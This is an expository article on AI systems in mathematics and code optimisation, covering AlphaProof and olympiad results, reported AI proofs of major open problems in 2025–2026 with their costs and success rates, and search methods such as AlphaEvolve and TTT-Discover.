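When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem by searching, DeepMind used test-time reinforcement learning. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, and AlphaProof practised on these and the original until it found a full solution. In a podcast summarised by a forum member in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples of variants, such as proving the statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

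The variants give AlphaProof some successes to learn from, as nearby bases did for the Generals.io agent. Training makes AlphaProof more likely to use tactics that worked on an easier version, and some of them may help with the original problem.

Chen and Jiang write that this training often led to proof strategies that the general network could not find even after days of searching. In Jones's Hex experiments, more search could largely make up for less training, but on the hardest olympiad problems it seems to have been a poor substitute for training on related problems.

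### The 2024 olympiad

People translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. Each problem was worth seven points, so the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold.

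The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. With that extra time, AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. The overall result was still well short of superhuman. Google DeepMind's announcement included no score without the training on variants, so the competition result alone does not show how much that training added to search.

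AlphaGeometry 2 relied much less on human examples. Its predecessor, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024), combined a language model with a program that derives new facts about a figure using fixed rules. When the program got stuck, the language model suggested an extra point or line to add. The system was trained on more than 100 million computer-generated geometry problems, so it needed no human proofs.

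DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry 2 on about ten times as much artificial data as its predecessor and gave it a much faster rule-based program. It could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53%. It solved the 2024 geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. In geometry, then, a computer could supply both the problems and the proofs for training, although people had written the rules of deduction.

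### Gold medals and perfect scores

In 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, solving five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that the models took less time than DeepMind's systems had in 2024, and that both companies presented their methods as more general. The models reasoned in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team attributed its result largely to increasing test-time compute, from seconds of reasoning to hours.

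Systems that used Lean remained competitive. *Aristotle* (2025) describes one that also reached gold-medal level that year. It planned in ordinary language, broke the problem into smaller results, translated those into Lean and searched for formal proofs.

A model can also learn to check proofs written in ordinary language. Sawant's *MaxProof* (2026) describes how the AI company MiniMax trained a model to write proofs, find errors in them and repair them. At test time, the model generates many proofs, criticises and improves them, and picks one through a knockout tournament. FeedBagel's *MaxProof* reports that the model scored 35 on the 2025 olympiad problems with this method.

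A system can therefore reach gold-medal level without an exact checker. This does not settle Hilton's doubts about informal checking, which concerned progress beyond human ability, because mathematicians can still check any olympiad solution themselves.

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social media app RedNote, announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad problems, as ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quoted a statement from the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Huawei's 42 points.

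Huawei used an agent designed for competitions. The agent converts each problem into a formal representation, goes back to check intermediate results, and can call on tools for algebra and for drawing figures, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). Xiaohongshu used a large language model called dots-note-3.0, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

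Neither company is known to have published its training compute or its compute per problem. The same is true of Google's and OpenAI's 2025 systems, apart from OpenAI's remark about hours of reasoning. Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* does give a cost for another system, which took $20 to $30 per problem and led a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs when it was evaluated.

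A perfect score matches the best human contestants but can't show whether a system is better than they are. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 contestants in 2026 also got full marks. An olympiad result can't go beyond existing human knowledge, because the organisers already have a solution to every problem.

In two years, AI systems went from 28 points to 42, solving every problem in the competition. This does answer one early doubt, raised in *AlphaProof and the IMO*, which suggested that the harder problems AlphaProof missed required more creativity and asked whether such systems could only grind out straightforward solutions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped mark the 2024 solutions, had already been impressed by a "non-obvious construction" in one of them.

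### Human mathematics or checked practice?

AlphaProof depended on human mathematics for its initial training, its practice problems and the library it used. Kripner and Straka also consider initial training on human material necessary, because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. They did not test this by leaving that training out, and they acknowledge that their project lacks proper ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its effect.

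Kripner and Straka's results give some idea of what a small amount of human material and compute can achieve. They trained a network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then practised on about 97,000 translated problems for 45 hours, using eight GPUs. The final version solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, when allowed 16 attempts at each. The project used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, and the prover can't yet handle problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

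Provers that start from large language models do much better. BFS-Prover solves 73% of the MiniF2F test problems and Seed-Prover 99.6%, though the number of attempts and the amount of search differ. Pretraining BFS-Prover's base model alone took about a thousand times as much compute as Kripner and Straka's whole project. But that pretraining also exposed the model to far more human text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of human text.

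Kripner and Straka found that training their prover on another 64 million tokens of human-written Lean code from GitHub, before the Mathlib proofs, did not improve its performance. This was a small test of one kind of data, but it suggests that a shortage of Lean code did not limit their prover.

The rapid improvement since 2024 also points towards compute and better methods. The mathematics needed for olympiad problems changed little over those two years, and most of it was already available in books and online. The biggest changes were in how developers trained their models and how long they let them reason. But companies may also have paid experts to write new problems and solutions, and outsiders cannot rule out a large contribution from this work without details of the training data.

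A version of AlphaProof trained without human text, proofs or problems would be a much clearer test, as AlphaGo Zero was for Go. Nobody appears to have built one that can solve olympiad problems across all subjects. AlphaGeometry comes closest, but it covers a narrow field in which a program can easily generate theorems and their proofs.

AlphaProof is also limited by what mathematics people have formalized in Mathlib. Chen and Jiang point out that DeepMind needed a separate geometry system because Mathlib had poor support for olympiad-style geometry. They expect more difficulty in research, where mathematicians often have to define new concepts and decide which statements are worth proving.

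## Open problems in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Unlike an olympiad problem, an open problem has no known answer, so an AI system that solves one has gone beyond what humans knew about that question. In 2025 AI systems were winning olympiad medals. By the end of November 2026 they had proved the unique games conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis and settled hundreds of less famous questions.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

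Most of the early successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them, some famous and some hardly studied. When Epoch AI's researchers introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems in *FrontierMath*, they wondered whether the first few solutions mattered and how hard people had tried to find them. Later solutions impressed specialists more. Jared Lichtman, an expert on Erdős problem 1196, thought GPT-5.4 Pro's solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs.

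These models were still unreliable. According to the technology site Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro produced a confident-sounding proof for every problem in First Proof, a test of ten research problems, but experts found only two of the proofs correct.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Let $u(n)$ be the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in the plane. Four points can form five such pairs, if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that $u(n)$ grows barely faster than $n$ itself, so that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

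$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that break this bound. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research.

OpenAI followed this at the start of August with ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a result about colouring. Suppose someone draws a line between every two guests at a party, choosing from $k$ colours. With two colours, six guests are enough to force a single-coloured triangle, and with three colours it takes 17. The model proved that the number of guests needed grows faster than $c^k$ for any fixed $c$. For all ten results, the model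 produced the arguments and translated them into Lean, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can do so by developing a singularity in finite time.

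The largest release came on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. It included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture is about puzzles with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the only acceptable value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy to solve, because choosing one value settles the values linked to it. Khot conjectured that a few conflicts make the problem extremely hard: for any small $\varepsilon$, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can be satisfied together from one in which at most $\varepsilon$ can. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) The theoretical computer scientist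 Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is NP-hard.

The same release contained a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to

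$$\left|\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

for some constant $C$. The integral is the number of primes one would expect if each number $t$ had a chance of $1/\ln t$ of being prime. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, with an error of roughly $x^{7/8}$ in place of $\sqrt{x}$, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. There are about $10^{38}$ primes below $10^{40}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the October result limits the error in that count to about $10^{35}$, and the full hypothesis limits it to about $10^{20}$.

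Two more major results followed on 26 October. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the discovery to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The second result was a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions.

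On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version, found with the company's Claude models and released as 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how he checked it within a day. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed six checkers.

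(A human may have got there first. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed to an announcement suggesting that Alessandro Masullo might have proved the hypothesis several months earlier, with about 2% as many pages.)

Three days later Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, known as VP≠VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger grids the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that avoids adding up all $n!$ products. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of additions and multiplications that Anthropic proved necessary as at least

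$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\ln n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough.

Progress on the permanent and the Riemann hypothesis continued after AI had passed the best human results. OpenAI's August set included a stronger lower bound for calculating the permanent, and its October release added one for a different measure of difficulty. The November proofs then settled Valiant's conjecture. The October result on the primes went beyond anything people had proved, and the full hypothesis was settled about six weeks later. If human knowledge had been the limit, these advances should have become harder to find once AI had used up what people knew.

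### Cost and success rate

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per solution. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the $2,000 as the cost of each solution, but he also noted, more importantly, that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

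The company was more open in October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. A simple division gives a success rate of

$$\frac{372}{4000} \approx 9.3\%$$

This rate includes partial successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the attempts. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which hardly changes either rate. At that point, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed.

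The October figure is lower than the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, probably because it covers a different set of problems. A success rate depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model. Another system, an agent that used a formal checker to guide its attempts, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (8.9%).

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result took as much compute as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

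The Navier–Stokes proof took a much larger effort. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents, which found the proof after 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Willison quotes the company's figures of 130 billion output tokens for this proof and 300 billion for all the problems it tried in that project. He estimates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would then be about $6.5 million.

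| Result | Compute for one result | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| August set | Not stated | $200 |
| Average October result | 1 to 20 million tokens | $100 to $1,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion output tokens | $6.5 million |

The first two rows exclude the cost of failed attempts. If a failed attempt in October cost as much as a successful one, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 including failures, because the model made nearly 11 attempts for each success. That is still very little for a problem that had occupied specialists for years. Failed attempts may well have run longer and cost more, though, because an agent can stop once it finds a proof.

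### Better models or more search?

Three hours is not much time to search for a proof that people had failed to find in decades, and older models could run that long too. The mathematician Xiaolei Wu had often tried to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous object in group theory, has a property called amenability. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the answer in OpenAI's list and guesses that he had lacked either the newest model or enough tokens.

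For a typical problem on the list, the newest model was probably the more important of the two. A small gain in the reliability of each step can make a practically impossible long proof feasible, as in the earlier example of a 200-step proof. OpenAI also cited a "step change in performance" of its internal model as one reason it attempted the Millennium Prize Problems when it did.

However, the average compute per result is low partly because it covers only the problems that the model solved, which were naturally those within reach of a short attempt. The model might solve the other 3,600 or so with a hundred times as much search, or no amount might be enough. OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce the October result on the primes, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours. The Navier–Stokes proof used somewhere between 6,500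 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. Search therefore still seems to matter a great deal for the hardest problems.

How a system searches also matters. In the trial on Erdős problems, a basic loop that wrote a proof, checked it and tried again could reproduce the more capable agent's successes, but it cost more on the hardest problems.

The cost per problem also excludes the cost of training. If a hypothetical model cost $2 billion to develop and produced only these 372 results, each would have cost more than $5 million. A real developer can spread that cost over everything else the model does. But a model that answers at low cost after training may still have needed an enormous amount of compute during training, just as AlphaGo Zero needed 29 million games before it could choose a strong move in seconds.

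The models were trained on a large share of published mathematics. Nobody has trained a comparable system without it, so the contribution of human text, separate from that of training compute, is still unknown. As with the olympiads, the timing is a clue, because human mathematics changed little between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, while developers changed the training, the amount of compute and the way models used it. Developers may also have bought new material from experts, but it is unlikely to have contained answers to problems that the experts could not solve.

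### Old techniques and new constructions

Roman Sauer, who works on geometry and group theory, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in a second paper. In October, Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

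The Yang–Mills proof also relies on earlier human work. Five outside experts examined it in November and accepted it, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the work the proof builds on. The October paper on the primes contains a new sieve (a method of filtering numbers to count primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Rubinstein's guide to the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis lists the published results that the proof uses.

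In some fields, human researchers were already close to a result. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been getting close to one of the quantum computing results in the October release. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone of their own.

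The proof of the unique games conjecture itself looks less like reuse. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper the night it was released and sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. Proofs in this area often use a code, which spreads information over a long string so a few random checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz found that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She said the code was built by a complicated recursive construction and was neither of the codes she would have expected. She also found the paper horribly written, with many irrelevant citations, and still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

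The release shows other signs of novelty. Aaronson writes that a new method for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices, in about $n^{9/4}$ steps, works completely differently from the methods behind the previous record of about $n^{2.37}$. OpenAI's model also answered a question that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, about whether a suitable source of yes-or-no answers could help a quantum computer carry out any operation. The answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected, so a system that only repeated expert opinion would have got it wrong.

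These are first impressions from a few specialists, mostly written before anyone had fully understood the proofs. They suggest that each description fits some of the proofs, and sometimes both fit the same one, since Sauer saw creativity in the reuse of his own technique. They do not show what share of the 372 results needed a new idea.

Reuse is weaker evidence for the knowledge limit than it first seems. Sauer's trick and the two problems were all in print, so other mathematicians could have connected them, but they lacked the time or luck to try that technique on those problems. Patel had expected models that had memorised so much to make this kind of connection. Human knowledge was important here, perhaps necessary, but the shortage was in the search for ways to combine it.

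The dispute over Navier–Stokes raises the possibility that more recent human work also helped. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely.

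The rumour was useful even without any leaked mathematics, because a developer who hears that a problem has a solution within reach knows where to use 300 billion tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day. They may have independently reached the necessary level of ability, or one may have learned that the other was close.

### How many important problems fell

A list of 372 problems could be mostly minor ones. djbinder (2026) tried to correct for this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

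Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372 (21%), in the October release alone. The share should be unusually large if AI is mainly searching for exceptions, as is commonly suspected. Counterexamples are often good targets for brute search because a computer can generate candidates and test each one, whereas proving that something holds in every case usually requires an argument.

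Counting mentions favours old problems, problems with memorable names and those used as assumptions in other theorems, so it measures attention better than difficulty or depth. The six months also coincide with a wave of announcements, and djbinder includes work by people with heavy AI assistance as well as work by AI alone. These limitations don't come close to explaining the change from less than one solution a year to 32 in half a year.

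A different ranking gives a broadly similar result. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by repeatedly asking language models which of two is more important. Leech and colleagues report that the October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500, or 18%. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus, and models that learned from the same literature may all favor the problems that were fashionable in it. Leech and colleagues also judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

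### What mathematicians had expected

In 2023 the Fields medallist Terence Tao wrote that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers. He was right about the year and the tools, but by October 2026 a model could often do the work after one prompt, without a human co-author. His 2024 forecast was too cautious. He expected that AI would need several years to solve the first FrontierMath problems, which have known answers but are hard even for specialists. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems that only top experts were supposed to be able to solve.

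In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that AI's mathematical abilities could be "jagged" for a long time, meaning very strong at some tasks and weak at others. By September, he was assuming in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that systems superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics would arrive soon. He wrote that AI was arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results, and that his earlier description had therefore not been wrong.

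Others misjudged the timing too. Wu had expected something like the October release to come about a year later than it did. On the evening before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove it, and he advised against being sure of such things. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named solving Millennium Prize Problems as a sign that it was time to worry.

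Hilton came closer when he argued that AI could pass human level in mathematics early because computers can check the proofs. For example, Rubinstein could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, although nobody could have read it in that time, let alone understood it.

Mathematics tests only part of Lee's argument, because mathematicians don't need slow real-world experiments and Lean can check proofs without them. But Lee's physics student also ran out of things to learn from textbooks, and AI continued to make progress in mathematics after reaching that point.

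### Unsolved problems and the choice of questions

More than two-thirds of djbinder's top 100 problems remained open at the start of December. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers have regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for it since the 1970s. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the second half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, the "mass gap", was also still open in late November. OpenAI published no results for roughly nine in ten of the problems it attempted for its October release.

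People chose nearly all the questions. Mathematicians had posed them over decades, and OpenAI decided which 4,000 to give its model. The group theorist Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often it failed. The published total only partly shows how often it failed, and without knowing how the problems were selected, nobody can say whether 9.3% is high or low for open problems in general. Wilton also argued that open problems are a resource the mathematical community created, and that their value comes from people. On this view, the models depended on human knowledge for their goals as well as their methods.

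In the same collection of reactions, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. No list of solved problems tests that ability. Conjectures and definitions are harder to score than proofs. Lean can check that a definition makes sense and that a theorem follows from it, but not whether the definition is fruitful. Litt observes that a computer could easily generate theorems forever by applying the rules of logic to the axioms, without producing anything mathematicians want.

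If the training signal determines what AI learns, theory-building should lag behind problem-solving, and Litt's assessment in September suggests that it did. The two overlap, though, because solving a hard problem sometimes requires inventing something, as OpenAI's model did with its new code. The model also built on its own mathematics, at least in short chains of results. Leech and colleagues describe a proof about equations with fractional solutions, a version of a question David Hilbert posed in 1900, that depends on two other new results from the same release. Four further papers in the release cite the new theorem about primes.

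Simplifying a proof also lies between the two, and one part of it, shortening the proof, is easy to score. Anthropic's team cut the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof to less than 0.5% of that length in five days, and Lean confirmed that the shorter version still proved the same theorems. Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed thirteen of its main steps. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas.

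One test of a new idea is whether others can use it, and mathematicians have already built on the unit distance disproof. By the start of August, less than three months after the disproof was announced, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that developed it further. In one of them, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another well-known problem linked to Erdős.

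## Algorithms and code: AI that improves on the best known solution

In many computing and mathematics problems, the goal is to find a better solution than any known, such as a faster program or a tighter packing of circles. A computer can score each attempt, and people have usually set the existing record. An AI system that beats the record has gone beyond human knowledge on that problem, though the improvement sometimes appears only in the fifth decimal place.

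Numerical scores also make learning easier because they reward small improvements. A program that runs 1% faster than the last one gets a slightly better score, whereas a model that fails every attempt at a proof gets no reward and learns nothing from those attempts.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves a program step by step. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

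1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few other good ones as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes a change to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database.

The database favoured high scores but kept some variety so that the search wouldn't get stuck on one idea. A small, fast model supplied many of the proposals, and a larger one supplied fewer but better ones.

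The best-known result is in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices, or grids of numbers, normally takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It set records for 14 matrix sizes, but only matched the record of 23 multiplications for 3×3.

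Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the solutions it matched probably can't be improved. At Google, it made a key program for training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

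People still contributed a good deal. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and they advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules, because they often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing the first results.

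### Training on the problem at hand

AlphaEvolve changes the prompts it gives its language models but doesn't train the models on their attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) added this training with a method called TTT-Discover. AlphaProof was trained on easier variants of a problem, but TTT-Discover trains a model directly on the problem it has to solve.

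A typical run makes 25,600 attempts, in 50 rounds of 512, and costs about $500. Many attempts start from an earlier solution, which the system chooses with a rule adapted from AlphaGo Zero's search. The adapted rule uses each option's best result instead of its average result.

The training also favours the best attempts. Suppose the record for a program is 2,000 microseconds. A model that always writes programs taking 2,100 microseconds has a good average but never breaks the record. A model that usually takes 4,000 but manages 1,900 once in a hundred attempts has a much worse average and does break it. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

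$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the highest scores. If three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 2, the fourth gets 71% of the weight with $\beta$ at 2 and 98% with $\beta$ at 5. The system adjusts $\beta$ during training, since a high value makes the early rounds unstable and a low one makes later improvements too small to notice.

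| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| GPU program on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |

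Erdős's problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in the first group and one in the second occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. The score is the count of the most common difference divided by $n$, for very large $n$. TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's score by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record, but both improvements were tiny.

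TTT-Discover only tied the record on two circle-packing problems, fell short of AlphaEvolve on a second autocorrelation inequality, and did no better than the top human entry in another GPU contest. In the AtCoder contest, it started from an earlier AI program that would have finished fifth.

The winning program in the GPU contest outperformed the best human entries without using a new concept. The organisers thought it used much the same strategy as those entries but carried it out better. It combined more operations into single steps, which reduced the time spent moving data in and out of memory.

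### Stronger models or more attempts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of their method and ran it again on the H100 task, with the same budget of 25,600 attempts.

| Method | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |
| Builds on earlier attempts, no training | 2,061 |
| Trains, but starts each attempt afresh | 5,274 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

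Independent attempts were the worst use of the compute, producing a program more than four times slower than the full method's. Training alone barely helped, and building on earlier attempts was not enough on its own to beat the best human. Each version was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap. More tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

On the mathematical problems, a stronger model and a better way of learning from attempts each helped, and which mattered more depended on the problem. With the full method and the same number of attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.380932 on Erdős's problem (lower is better), just short of the human record, while the model with about 120 billion reached 0.380876. Even without training, the larger model reached 0.380906 in independent attempts. On the first autocorrelation inequality, though,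 the smaller model with training (1.50525) beat the larger one without it (1.51004).

Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, also suggests that a better model can replace a lot of search. FunSearch used small models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands. The two systems differ in many other ways, but when Novikov and colleagues left out AlphaEvolve's larger model, its results on matrix multiplication got worse. They also got worse when every proposal started from the same initial program.

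A system can learn from its attempts without retraining the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced the training in TTT-Discover with a memory that the system updates as it works, and kept the rest. The memory version did better on all five mathematical tasks they tried and used about 83% to 85% less computation.

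### Agents that speed up training

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve the code for training a small language model, in a project called autoresearch (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). The agent changed the code, trained a model for about five minutes on one GPU, and kept the change if the model predicted text better. Over about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, or 3%. Together, the kept changes reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

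Karpathy had tuned this code himself and missed these improvements. He called them real but not yet groundbreaking research. Most were adjustments to numerical settings, and the agent also tried changing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Even when testing is quick and automatic, a lucky seed can raise the score without improving the method.

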